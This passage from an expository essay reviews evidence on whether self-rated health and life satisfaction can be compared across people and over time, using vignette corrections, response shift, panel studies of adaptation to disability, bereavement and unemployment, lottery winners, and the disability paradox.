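- person i's cut-points depend on characteristics such as age, income and schooling, so that tᵢₖ = Xᵢgₖ;
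- the person's own health also depends on such characteristics, so that Hᵢ = Zᵢb + error.

The vignette ratings determine g, the effect of each characteristic on the cut-points. The model then applies those cut-points to people's ratings of themselves, and b gives the differences in health that remain. Without vignettes, the model cannot separate a difference in health from an equal shift in all the cut-points. If rich people's cut-points were all five points higher than poor people's, rich people would give the same answers as if they had poor people's cut-points and their health were five points worse.

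The method rests on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means people use the same cut-points for the vignettes as for themselves. If Ravi is harder on himself than on strangers and calls other people's health good from 50 upwards, he rates the man's health good and his own fair. The correction then puts Ravi below the man, although Ravi is healthier. *Vignette equivalence* means everyone reads the description as the same level of health. A farmer whose well is a kilometre away may think someone who is breathless after 200 metres is badly disabled, while an office worker with a car may not.

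There is little direct evidence against these assumptions, mostly because few of the tests have been demanding. Bago d'Uva, van Doorslaer and colleagues (2008), in *Does Reporting Heterogeneity Bias the Measurement of Health Disparities?*, describe a check that Murray and colleagues made in 2003 using World Health Organization surveys. If people understand the vignettes in the same way, they should rank them in the same order. Rankings did differ by age, sex and education, but these characteristics and features of the questionnaire together explained less than 0.1 per cent of the variation. This is only partly reassuring, because a group that judged every description to be ten points worse than everyone else did would still rank them in the same order. The check also does not test response consistency. Rankings were less consistent in poorer countries, where researchers most need the correction.

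### Health reports in Indonesia, India and China

Bago d'Uva and colleagues applied the model to about 20,000 adults in Indonesia, the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh and three Chinese provinces, surveyed in 2000 and 2001. People rated their own difficulties over the past 30 days in six areas: mobility, memory and concentration, pain, self-care, usual activities, and distress. Subsamples also rated vignettes. One vignette described a person who has chest pains and gets breathless after walking up to 200 metres. In Indonesia, 36 per cent of respondents called this a severe mobility problem, 35 per cent a moderate one, 19 per cent a mild one and 7 per cent no problem at all.

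Some of that disagreement was between rich and poor, old and young, and men and women. Richer people tended to have higher standards, as one would expect if poverty teaches people to put up with more. In China, someone on the edge of the richest fifth was about 6 per cent less likely to say that a vignette involved no pain than someone on the edge of the poorest fifth. The largest such difference in India was about 4 per cent, and in Indonesia there was hardly any. Older people were generally stricter than younger people. In India and China, women were stricter than men, especially about pain.

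Schooling mostly did not have the effect Sen's account suggests. In India and Indonesia, better-educated people either used the same cut-points as others or were more lenient. They were stricter only in China, and only when rating pain, memory and concentration.

The correction therefore widened the measured health gap between rich and poor and, outside China, slightly narrowed the gap by education. The estimated effect of income on health rose in 14 of 18 cases (six areas of health in each of three countries). For self-care in India it rose from 0.074 to 0.124, a large relative change in a modest effect. Bago d'Uva and colleagues also calculated a concentration index, which is zero when good health is spread evenly across incomes and positive when the rich have more of it. In most cases the correction changed the index by no more than 0.005. The big exceptions were both in China, where the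 index rose by 76 per cent for pain (from about 0.025 to 0.044) and by 39 per cent for distress.

Bago d'Uva and colleagues had expected the correction to make a larger difference. Child deaths and malnutrition are much more unequal in poor countries than self-reported health is. If low standards among the poor explain this, correcting for standards should have widened the gap in reported health between rich and poor a good deal. Standards may differ little, or the vignettes may have failed to capture the differences, and the researchers lean towards the second explanation. The correction was largest in the Chinese sample, which also had the most schooling, so the exercise may work better with educated respondents. The questions were also quite specific, and "How much difficulty did you have with moving around?" leaves less room for personal standards than "How is your health?"

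They also doubt that researchers should remove every difference in cut-points. If women judge the same description of pain more harshly than men do, pain may actually be worse for women, and correcting for the difference would remove part of what the survey was meant to measure.

Chen and Mahal used hospital stays, chronic diseases and disabilities instead of vignettes in their study of older Indians. Within regions, sex and education made little difference to how people with similar records rated their health. Among city dwellers with at least primary schooling, southerners had to be in better health than easterners before they called it good or excellent, but also in worse health before they called it poor. Kerala is in the south and Bihar in the east, so Chen and Mahal see limited support for Sen here. The support is limited partly because southerners avoided both ends of the scale, whereas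 a general rise in expectations would have moved all the cut-points upwards. But their method cannot detect such a uniform shift, because it looks the same as a difference in health.

### Patients' ratings of other conditions

Groups are hard to compare when their standards differ. For hedonic adaptation, the question is whether people's standards change after they fall ill. Paul, Nguemdjo and colleagues (2021), in *Does Self-Assessed Health Reflect the True Health State?*, found that Russians with a chronic disease rated their health better the longer they had lived with it. They took this as a sign of psychological adaptation, but patients who had only come to expect less would give the same answers.

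In *Are They Really That Happy?*, Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008) looked for recalibration by having patients rate many conditions besides their own. They used an internet panel to recruit 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither. Everyone rated the quality of life in 25 situations, from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). The situations ranged from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down, and included having a hated boss, being in a bad marriage, and having lung disease or diabetes, both of which were briefly described.

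Lung patients ranked lung disease higher than healthy people did, and diabetes patients did the same for diabetes, but neither group ranked the other's disease higher. The three groups' average ratings across the whole list were about the same, as were their highest and lowest ratings. Patients therefore had not just shifted their use of the scale upwards, which would have raised all their ratings and left their own disease in the same place in the order.

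This is good evidence against a general shift in scale use, but weaker evidence about how patients rate themselves. On average, healthy people rated the description of lung disease at 54, while patients who said it matched their own condition rated their own quality of life at 72. The test statistics imply that lung patients rated the description only about 3 points higher than healthy people did, so most of the 18-point gap appears only when patients rate their own lives. Much of this may be because their lives contain a lot besides lung disease. But a patient could also rate dandruff and bad marriages on the ordinary scale, then rate her own life by how good it is for someone with bad lungs. That would violate response consistency, and Lacey and colleagues' test would not detect it. This is less of a concern for diabetes, where patients rated the description roughly 10 points higher than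 healthy people did, which accounts for most of the 12-point gap.

People sometimes rate their health by comparison with others their age. Lacey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which older adults rated their health higher when the top of the scale was perfect health "for someone your age" than when it was perfect health for a 20-year-old. When the top was just "perfect health", they seemed to assume it meant perfect health for someone their own age.

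### Remembered and past ratings

Another approach is the *then-test*, which Howard proposed in 1979. Patients rate their present state and then re-rate their earlier state by their present standards. The injured woman said 4 a few weeks after the accident and says 6 now. If she still gives those first weeks a 4, her use of the scale hasn't changed and the recovery looks real. If she now gives them a 6, her standard for a 6 has changed but her state has not improved.

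Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies that looked for response shift with this and other methods. Response shift was found in 87 per cent of the studies, but most had tested for it many times. Of 2,085 tests for recalibration, 28 per cent were positive. Most of the median effects were between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations, and effects varied widely around them.

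The then-test relies on memory, which can be unreliable. Vanier and colleagues explain that people may reconstruct the past by starting from how they feel now and adjusting for how they believe things have changed. If the woman believes that time heals, she may remember the first weeks as a 3 whatever they were like. This would also appear as recalibration on the then-test, but in the opposite direction.

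Economists have tried something similar with large surveys. In *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, Kaiser (2022) warned that standard methods may mislead if people's answers are not comparable over time. He proposed using people's memories of their past life satisfaction to estimate differences in how they use the scale and correct for them.

Between 1997 and 2009, except in 2002, the British Household Panel Survey asked people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 1 to 7 and to say whether they were more or less satisfied than a year earlier. Work by Prati and Senik and by Kaiser found that 37 per cent of those who gave the same number two years running also said that they felt better or worse. Kaiser and Prati (2025), in *Why you should measure subjective changes*, cite this as evidence that the difference between two ratings is a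 blunt measure. The 37 per cent should not be read as the share of people who changed how they use the scale, because someone who goes from 4.6 to 5.4 feels better but answers 5 both times. In an analysis of over 27,000 people in the same survey, Prati also found widespread inconsistencies that the scale alone could not explain, and traced some of them to biased recall.

Kaiser and Prati propose asking people directly how their satisfaction has changed, which avoids comparing two uses of the scale. In the British data, events such as job loss, divorce and widowhood explained more than 5 per cent of the variation in answers to that question, over ten times their share of the variation in the difference between yearly ratings. In a new online sample of 1,006 people, the advantage was about fourfold. This shows that the direct question is more sensitive, though perhaps by less than it seems,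 since people who have just lost their jobs may say they are less satisfied than last year because they assume they must be.

All these methods assume that a person has a fairly stable way of rating their life as a number. Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) examined that process through long interviews in *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*. Their results count against simply assuming that the steps between numbers are equal, that different people mean the same thing by a 7, or that one person means the same thing by it from year to year.

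### How much recovery recalibration could explain

Sawatzky and colleagues' median recalibrations of 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations equal roughly 0.4 to 0.6 of a point on a 0-to-10 life satisfaction scale, if the standard deviation is 2 points. Recalibration would then leave most of the injured woman's rise from 4 to 6 unexplained, but it could account for all of a half-point recovery. The 18-point gap for lung disease is about 0.8 standard deviations, so a typical recalibration would account for between a quarter and two-fifths of it. These are averages from very mixed studies, and any one patient may have recalibrated far more or not at all.

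Some evidence also comes from measures of more than satisfaction. Clark and Georgellis (2010), in *Back to Baseline in Britain*, found that recovery after events such as widowhood followed nearly the same course on a twelve-item scale of psychological functioning as on life satisfaction. To produce this result, recalibration would have had to distort both measures in much the same way.

So recalibration probably does not explain most of the large recoveries people report. It is a bigger problem for claims that a recovery is complete. Someone who reports 7 before a loss and 7 again five years later may still be half a point worse off, and an ordinary-sized shift in how they use the scale would hide the difference.

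## How far life satisfaction recovers after disability and other shocks

### Lottery winners and accident victims

The most cited study of recovery is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), by the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people recently paralysed in accidents, and 22 controls. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the controls at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96.

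Brickman's team found that paralysed accident victims were less happy than the controls, by a statistically significant margin of more than three quarters of a standard deviation. A gap of that size would put the average control above about 78 per cent of the victims. The team was surprised that the victims still scored above the middle of the scale. The lottery winners scored higher than the controls, but not significantly. With 22 people in each of these two groups, a study like this would miss a true difference of 0.6 standard deviations about half the time. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) point out in *Does Happiness Adapt?* that Brickman's team did not claim, as many retellings do, that the winners were no happier than anyone else or that the paralysed were as happy as the able-bodied.

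Even a much larger study of the same design could not have measured adaptation, because it would have asked people only once, after the event. The victims' average of 2.96 could mean that their happiness fell from 3.8 to that level and never recovered, or that it fell to 1 and then regained most of the loss. The victims may also have differed from the controls before their accidents. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) suggests that outgoing people may do more of the things that cause spinal injuries, so paraplegics may have been happier than average to begin with. The victims did recall a very happy past (4.41, against 3.32 for the controls), but people who have just lost the use of their legs may well remember their earlier lives too fondly.

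The study became key evidence for *set-point theory*, which holds that each person has a usual level of happiness, fixed largely by genes, and returns to it after almost any event. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* traces the idea's changing names from "adaptation level" in 1948 to "set point" in 1996. Supporters could point to estimates that genes account for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences in people's well-being, and perhaps 80 per cent of those in its long-term level, while income, health and marriage explain little of the variation.

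Neither fact shows that people recover from losses, because a rare event can permanently lower the satisfaction of everyone it happens to and still explain little of the variation in satisfaction across a population. In the British survey that Oswald and Powdthavee used, 4.5 per cent of answers came from people too disabled to work. If each of them were permanently a full point less satisfied on the survey's 7-point scale, disability would still explain only about 2.5 per cent of the variation.

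### How panel surveys measure recovery

Panel surveys interview the same people every year. Two of the longest are the German Socio-Economic Panel, which began in 1984, and the British Household Panel Survey, which began in 1991. When participants become disabled, lose their jobs or lose a spouse, researchers can compare their answers from before and after.

Clark and colleagues' method, which Ta (2019), in *Adaptation To Disability*, applied to disability, uses an equation of this form:

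LSᵢₜ = αᵢ + βXᵢₜ + θ₀D₀ᵢₜ + θ₁D₁ᵢₜ + θ₂D₂ᵢₜ + θ₃D₃ᵢₜ + error

LSᵢₜ is person i's life satisfaction in year t. X stands for other things that change over time and may affect life satisfaction, such as income and marital status. D₀ equals 1 in the year the person becomes disabled and 0 otherwise, D₁ equals 1 if they have been disabled for one to two years, and so on up to D₃, for three years or more. The fixed effect αᵢ is the person's usual level of life satisfaction. It removes every difference between people that stays the same over time, so a cheerful person's answers count only by how much they differ from that person's usual level.

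The θs trace the loss over time. If nobody adapts, they are all about equally negative. If people adapt partly, the later ones are closer to zero, and if they adapt fully, the last one is zero. This gives a simple measure:

adapted share = 1 − (long-run drop ÷ initial drop)

The life satisfaction of the woman with the spinal injury fell from 7 to 4, then rose to 6. Her initial drop was 3 and her long-run drop is 1, so her adapted share is 1 − 1/3, or 67 per cent. Someone who fell by 0.3 of a point and regained 0.2 would have the same adapted share but a much smaller loss.

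Annual interviews can also miss the point when life satisfaction is lowest. If the woman's first interview after the injury came at six months, when she would have said 5, her initial drop would appear to be 2 points and her adapted share only 50 per cent.

### Conflicting estimates for disability

In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas used both panels to follow 679 Germans and 272 Britons who acquired a long-term disability. The German data covered about seven years before the disability and seven years after it, and the British data covered somewhat fewer. Satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. People with severe disabilities ended up more than one standard deviation below their old level, with no sign of a rebound.

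Oswald and Powdthavee used the same two surveys and found considerable recovery. In the British data, they counted people as disabled if they described their work situation as "long term sick or disabled". They called the disability severe if the person was unable to do one or more of four things: housework, climbing stairs, dressing, or walking for ten minutes.

Their simplest evidence comes from 61 people who became disabled and were still disabled two years later. Their life satisfaction averaged 4.8 on the 7-point scale in each of the two years before, 3.7 in the year they became disabled and 4.1 two years after that. They therefore regained about 36 per cent of the loss, although a rise of 0.4 among 61 people could easily be chance. Among the ten who had become disabled through an accident, life satisfaction dropped by nearly two points and then recovered slightly more than half of that.

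The regressions use the whole sample and estimate the loss after three years of disability:

| British estimates | Initial drop | Drop after three years | Adapted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate disability, random effects | 0.627 | 0.767 | −22% |
| Severe disability, random effects | 0.959 | 1.057 | −10% |
| Moderate disability, fixed effects | 0.407 | 0.196 | 52% |
| Severe disability, fixed effects | 0.600 | 0.405 | 33% |

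Oswald and Powdthavee's headline figures of roughly 50 and 30 per cent come from the two fixed-effects rows, and they are less precise than they look. For moderate disability, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the later drop runs from almost zero to 0.39. Even if the initial drop were exactly 0.407, the adapted share could be anywhere from 5 to 99 per cent. For severe disability, the same calculation gives about 11 to 54 per cent.

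The random-effects rows come from the same people and show no adaptation. A random-effects model also draws on differences between people, and these can hide a recovery. Suppose everyone who becomes disabled loses two points of life satisfaction at first and regains one within three years. Half of them used to say 8, and their disability clears up within a year. The other half used to say 5 and stay disabled. In the first year the two groups say 6 and 3, an average of 4.5. After three years only the second group is still disabled, and they now say 4. The average for disabled people has fallen from 4.5 to 4, although everyone who stayed disabled has improved.

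*The dynamic effects of becoming disabled on work, wages and wellbeing* (Dickson, Skinner and Forrester-Jones, 2024) followed working-age people in Britain from 1991 to 2018, measuring distress with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. People who went on to have longer spells of disability were already more distressed before those spells began. When the researchers pooled everyone and adjusted only for characteristics such as age and education, distress was 3.8 points higher at onset and still 3.9 points higher in the eighth year. When they compared each person with themselves at other times, distress was 3.4 points higher at onset, 2.3 and 1.7 points higher in the next two years, and not detectably different after that.

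Oswald and Powdthavee suspected that Lucas found no adaptation because his multilevel models were closer to random-effects models, but they still found some adaptation when they fitted multilevel models to the German data.

The two analyses also differ on the size of the initial loss. In Oswald and Powdthavee's German fixed-effects estimates, satisfaction drops by 0.32 on a 0-to-10 scale, about 0.17 standard deviations, and the drop shrinks to 0.13 after three years. Lucas's smallest loss was more than twice that initial drop. As Ta explains, Lucas included only people who stayed disabled for at least three years, whereas Oswald and Powdthavee's estimates count anyone who said they were disabled that year. Many of the people in their sample therefore probably had milder or shorter disabilities, which would explain the smaller loss and may explain some of the recovery.

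### Definitions, thresholds and dropout

Ta's own results show how much the definition of disability matters. She used a newer British panel, Understanding Society, and counted anyone who reported a long-standing physical or mental impairment, illness or disability. This gave 124,417 yearly reports of disability between 2009 and 2018. If she had counted only people who described their work situation as long-term sick or disabled, she would have had 12,789. On the broad definition, becoming disabled lowered life satisfaction by just 0.10 on a 7-point scale, so there was little to recover from, and the loss was still 0.09 after three years or more.

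Ta then restricted the sample to people whose satisfaction had fallen when they became disabled, because only they could show a recovery. Across physical, mental and general disability, the share who had adapted ranged from 24 to 82 per cent. For general disability, it was 35 per cent when she measured the fall from the year before and 82 per cent when she used the average of all earlier years.

But Ta's restricted figures probably overstate adaptation, because they include only people whose scores fell. Consider a man whose disability doesn't affect his satisfaction, which stays at 5, but whose answers vary between 4 and 6. He enters the restricted sample only if his answer happens to fall in the year he becomes disabled, say from 6 to 4. The next year he will probably answer closer to 5, which will look like adaptation even though his satisfaction never changed.

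A loss that is not statistically significant can also be mistaken for full recovery. On the broad definition, men's satisfaction fell by 0.079 at onset and was still 0.048 lower after three years or more. Because the later figure is not significantly different from zero, Ta follows the usual rule and counts the men as fully adapted. By the formula above, they had regained about 39 per cent of a small loss.

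The most optimistic results come from Pagán-Rodríguez. Ta reports that he found full adaptation in 2010 among people who had been disabled for six years or more. In 2012, he found that after five years German men aged 21 to 58 had regained their overall life satisfaction and their satisfaction with household income and housing, but had recovered only 40 to 50 per cent of their loss in some other areas of life. He may have found more recovery partly because he followed people for longer, since a study that stops after three years cannot detect a recovery that takes six. But the longer a study runs, the fewer disabled people remain in it, and in a smaller group a real loss is more likely to fall short of statistical significance.

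Dropout could also make satisfaction appear to recover. If the people who cope worst die or stop answering, their large falls count towards the initial drop but not towards the drop measured in later years, even with fixed effects. Oswald and Powdthavee found no significant difference in whether people who had just become disabled left the survey the next year, and low satisfaction did not predict leaving either. When they kept only Britons who had answered every year, the adapted shares rose to 90 per cent for moderate disability and 64 per cent for severe. A similar restriction in the German data lowered the estimate.

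Some disabled people also leave the group by recovering. In Dickson and colleagues' data, only 57 per cent of people who reported a disability reported one again at their next interview. Studies usually handle this by following people only while they remain disabled, but someone whose disability becomes less severe can stay in the sample. Oswald and Powdthavee give the example of a blind person who learns Braille and is happier by the next survey. They reply that other people's conditions are getting worse at the same time. That is a fair point, but nobody knows whether the improvements and declines balance.

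The studies do not support a single figure for how much of their lost life satisfaction people regain after disability. On average they probably regain some of it, but people with severe and lasting disabilities probably regain much less. Lucas's results are a good reason not to assume that people in this group will return to their earlier level.

### Satisfaction recovers more than self-rated health

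Stockel (2023), in *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, followed over 9,000 people in Understanding Society who developed a long-standing illness or disability. Their life satisfaction and self-rated health both fell sharply and then partly recovered, but life satisfaction recovered more, and the gap between them persisted. The size of the fall and of the recovery varied considerably with the severity of the illness or disability and between demographic groups.

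de Hond, Bakx and Versteegh (2018), in *Can time heal all wounds?*, found a sharper contrast among 5,341 people in Europe and Israel, whose average age was 72. All had chronic illnesses and had become unable to do one or more everyday tasks, such as shopping or managing money. Their life satisfaction rose again the longer they lived with their limitations. According to the model, someone with the average number of limitations (2.4) was back at about their old level after five and a half years. Their ratings of their own health did not recover at all.

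These people went on saying that their health was bad while becoming more satisfied with their lives. A general change in how people use rating scales does not easily explain this, since it should have raised both ratings. The pattern also suggests that they were not denying their condition. De Hond and colleagues think the wording may matter, because a question about health directs attention to what the person can no longer do, while a question about life also covers family, home and friends.

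A survey that asked only about life satisfaction would have missed most of what these people had lost, but one extra question revealed it. That question might not be enough after a very long time. De Hond and colleagues cite a study by Cubí-Mollà and others, which found that people's ratings of their health do adapt to chronic illness after about 20 years.

### Marriage, bereavement and unemployment

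Clark and colleagues used the same method to study six events in twenty years of West German data: more than 2,000 marriages, nearly 700 divorces and 500 bereavements, about 2,100 spells of unemployment, 1,600 layoffs and over 3,000 births.

The death of a spouse had the largest immediate effect, but most of it had faded after two years. The boost from marriage also faded, and people who had been divorced for five years or more were, if anything, more satisfied than before. Parents were less satisfied by the time the child was two or three. Clark and colleagues describe adaptation to all of these events as complete, which for children means that pleasure had given way to some dissatisfaction.

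Unemployment was different. For men it "starts off bad and pretty much stays bad", with little recovery over five years. Women showed some recovery after four years, though few had been unemployed that long. Men and women who had been laid off, however, recovered quickly. The regressions adjust for whether the person has a job now, so the contrast suggests that the lasting harm comes from being out of work rather than from the memory of losing a job. They also adjust for household income, so lower income doesn't explain all of the loss in life satisfaction.

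The finding on divorce depends heavily on the baseline. Men's satisfaction had been falling for up to four years before a divorce and women's for two. Because Clark and colleagues estimated the effects before and after divorce in separate regressions, the unhappy last years of the marriage counted as part of a person's normal level. A man might rate his satisfaction 7 for three years, 5 for the last two years of his marriage, and 6 several years after the divorce. He is then one point below his level when the marriage was good, 0.2 below his average for the five years, and one point above his level just before the divorce. All three comparisons are legitimate, but only the comparison with the good years measures the whole loss.

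Lucas, one of Clark's co-authors, had drawn less optimistic conclusions from the same German panel. In his analyses, widows and widowers came within about 0.15 of a point of their earlier satisfaction, but took around seven years to get there, and divorced people suffered what looked like a permanent loss. Both analyses found that widowed people recovered nearly all of their earlier satisfaction and that unemployment caused lasting losses.

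People also vary widely around these averages. Lucas found that marriage made almost no lasting difference to satisfaction on average. But the standard deviation of the change was about one point on the 0-to-10 scale, so nearly a third of people ended up more than a point above or below their old level.

In 2012 the psychologist Maike Luhmann and her colleagues published a meta-analysis of 188 longitudinal publications on eight family and work events. The effects varied considerably between events, and whether people generally consider an event desirable did not predict them. Most events had stronger and more consistent effects on how people judged their lives than on how they felt.

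### Later studies of lottery winners

Lotteries are useful to researchers because, among people who hold the same number of tickets, chance decides who wins. Winners and losers should therefore have been about equally happy beforehand, an assumption researchers can't make about disabled and non-disabled people.

Jonathan Gardner and Andrew Oswald (2007) studied Britons in the household panel who had won between £1,000 and £120,000. Two years after the win, the winners' scores on the distress questionnaire had improved by 1.4 points compared with those of people who had won little or nothing. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draws. Big winners were more satisfied with their lives than matched players who had not won big, and the difference showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and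 mental health were significantly smaller.

The most famous example of people getting used to good fortune, winning the lottery, does not hold up well, at least for life satisfaction. The Swedish winners seem to have remained more satisfied with their lives, in large part because they were more satisfied with their finances, although they felt only a little happier.

### When a loss remains in the report

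Panel studies show that people do not return to a set point after every loss, so a satisfaction rating given years later can still contain information about the loss. An unemployed man who still gives a low rating in his fourth year out of work is accurately reporting how unemployment has affected him.

Oswald and Powdthavee argue that a lasting loss is evidence against recalibration, since people who had thoroughly changed how they use the scale would presumably report no loss. But partial recalibration could still explain the 0.2 points that severely disabled people regained, in which case the remaining 0.4-point loss understates the harm.

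A low rating years later is therefore better evidence of lasting harm than a normal rating is of no lasting harm. Dickson and colleagues detected no extra distress after the third year of disability. Yet by the sixth year, people who kept working were working about 10 fewer hours a week than they had two years before they became disabled, and by the eighth year, nearly 12 fewer. Some may have been glad to work less, but many had probably lost income they needed.

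Oswald and Powdthavee's interest was partly legal. They proposed that courts could set compensation at the amount that would return an injured person to their original level of well-being, and that awards should be smaller where people adapt. In their model, a claimant who has adapted completely would still receive her lost earnings, but nothing for being unable to walk. A hedonist could accept that, but an objective list theorist would object that the court had used her ability to cope as a reason to award her less.

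## Why disabled people rate their lives higher than others expect

Panel surveys compare disabled people with their earlier selves, while the disability paradox comes from comparing how disabled people rate their lives with how other people imagine those lives. The gap could mean that disabled people are overlooking or hiding something, or that other people imagine disabled people's lives inaccurately.

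### Albrecht and Devlieger's interviews

For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent said their quality of life was good or excellent. They concluded that quality of life depended on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on harmonious relations with other people and one's surroundings. They found this both among people who said their quality of life was good and among those who said it was poor. Drawing on the same study, Hoppe (2013) adds in *Chronic Illness as a Source of Happiness* that people who reported better lives had found this balance and were free of pain, fatigue and loss of control.

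*A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the paralysing disease ALS who live with feeding tubes, found that they described their quality of life by naming the good things they still experienced. They did not weigh these against the bad things or compare their lives with how they had been before. Pain, fatigue and being unable to communicate mattered because they got in the way of having good experiences at all. If people answer this way, someone who says that life is good may be right about the good things in it but have made no deduction for what the illness took away.

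The figure of 54.3 per cent is weak evidence. Nearly half of the people interviewed did not call their quality of life good or excellent, and the study had no non-disabled comparison group. Semi-structured interviews can show how people think about their lives, but they are a poor way to estimate how common a view is. Even a random sample of 153 people would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the true share could be below half.

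Results for other groups vary. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* describes an earlier study in which over 70 per cent of stroke survivors, most of them with some remaining disability, rated their health as good or excellent. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review of 39 studies, found that these adults rated their lives higher than other people did on their behalf. But only seven of the studies clearly reported a good quality of life, so people's ratings can be higher than others expect without being very high.

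In a 2023 literature review, the philosopher Avram Hiller found that disabled people in most studies rated their well-being somewhat lower than non-disabled people rated theirs, and that people with certain disabilities rated theirs much lower. He also found strong evidence that most disabled people lead good lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) cites his review to correct the stronger claim, often made by disability scholars, that disabled people rate their well-being about the same as everyone else does.

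Tom Koch, who writes on bioethics, argued in *The illusion of paradox* (2000), a reply to Albrecht and Devlieger, that there was no paradox to explain. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* (Hashmi, Keating and colleagues, 2024) reports his suggestion that social support, money, personal outlook and ways of coping could account for the high ratings. *Quality of Life and the Problem with QALY Researchers* (Koch, 2005) argues at more length that high ratings are surprising only to someone who assumes that a medical condition largely determines how good a life is. Koch thinks quality of life also depends on age, education, work, family, income, expectations, and whether the pavements have dropped kerbs. A researcher who describes only paraplegia when asking a healthy person for a rating leaves out most of the information needed to answer.

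Koch is surely right about that, but missing information doesn't explain why the guesses are too low. We might expect people who knew nothing about life with paraplegia to guess too high about as often as too low.

### Dialysis patients and healthy controls

In 1978, David Sackett and George Torrance found that dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) tested three explanations for gaps like this. Healthy people might overestimate how bad the illness is. Patients might exaggerate how well they feel, perhaps because they don't want to seem like complainers to their carers. Or healthy people might remember their own moods as worse than they were, and so guess too low for everybody.

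Haemodialysis uses a machine to filter the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, usually for about three hours, three times a week. Patients must also follow a strict diet and drink very little. Riis and colleagues matched 49 patients with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a palmtop computer that beeped at random times during the day, about every 90 minutes. At each beep, they rated their mood just before it, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Afterwards, they estimated their average mood for that week. They also estimated what it would be in circumstances other than their own.

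| Average mood | Dialysis patients | Healthy controls |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Same week, as recalled afterwards | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | Not asked |

The healthy people expected that dialysis would put them in an unpleasant mood on average, but the patients' moods were mostly pleasant. The patients also remembered their week accurately, so they probably weren't exaggerating. The healthy people remembered their own week as worse than it was by only 0.23 of a point, but their guess about mood on dialysis was too low by 1.08 points.

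It is less certain that the patients felt as good as the controls. The difference of 0.13 was not statistically significant, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.32, so the true difference could be 0.3. That would be a moderate loss, because people's weekly averages had a standard deviation of only about half a point. It would still be far smaller than the loss predicted by the healthy people, who rated their own mood in a typical week at 0.67 and expected dialysis to lower it by more than a point.

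Only 35 per cent of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and cheerful patients might have been more willing. Riis and colleagues checked this by giving a short questionnaire to most of those who refused. The refusers' average was 0.74, although it came from one overall rating per person rather than a week of samples. The study shows that the patients' mood was close to that of healthy people. Adaptation is the most likely reason, but the study couldn't observe it directly because it has no measurements from before the patients became ill.

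### The focusing illusion and the first weeks

One reason for guessing too low is the *focusing illusion*. When people estimate how an event would affect their well-being, they concentrate on what it would change and neglect what would stay the same. Dialysis takes nine hours out of roughly 112 waking hours a week. Suppose that a patient's mood is −1 on the machine and 0.8 the rest of the time. The weekly average is then 0.66. A healthy person who knew both of those numbers would have to give the machine about two thirds of the weight, instead of 8 per cent, to arrive at −0.38. (Real patients are also tired and thirsty at other times, so this simplifies.)

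Koch describes the same habit differently, saying that when sighted people are asked about blindness, they imagine suddenly losing their sight. He regards this as a basic flaw in asking healthy people about such conditions at all. Riis and colleagues, however, cite two earlier studies that some of them worked on, which found the focusing illusion a less plausible explanation in the case of illness. They put more weight on people's failure to foresee adaptation.

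A healthy person who tries to imagine being a dialysis patient may instead imagine *becoming* one, with the diagnosis, the fear and the first weeks of treatment. Riis and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling most of the controls to imagine they had been on dialysis for at least a year. It hardly helped, since those controls still averaged −0.35. Perhaps they couldn't picture a year of getting used to something, or thought nobody gets used to dialysis.

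The patients made the opposite mistake, estimating that their average mood would have been 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above the 0.83 of healthy people. Nearly all the patients had known life without dialysis, so inexperience is a poor explanation. Riis and colleagues suggest that they were imagining the relief of being cured, which would fade.

Such errors affect medical decisions. Someone who overestimates how miserable life with a colostomy would be may refuse one that they need.

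### Stigma and physicians' expectations

*Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 714 American physicians in seven specialties, with a response rate of 61 per cent. Although doctors meet many disabled people, 82.4 per cent of respondents said that people with significant disability in general have a worse quality of life than non-disabled people.

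This figure combines the answers "a little worse" and "a lot worse", though writers on disability often treat it as a measure of prejudice. A physician who ticked "a little worse" would be in line with most of the studies in Hiller's review. The other answers are more worrying, since only 40.7 per cent of the physicians were very confident that they could give disabled patients the same quality of care as others, and only 56.5 per cent strongly agreed that they welcomed such patients. In focus groups held by Lagu, Haywood and colleagues for *'I Am Not The Doctor For You'* (2022), some physicians said that they had tried to discharge disabled people from their practices. They complained about poor reimbursement and the demands of disability law, so reluctance to treat disabled patients doesn't always come from contempt for their lives.

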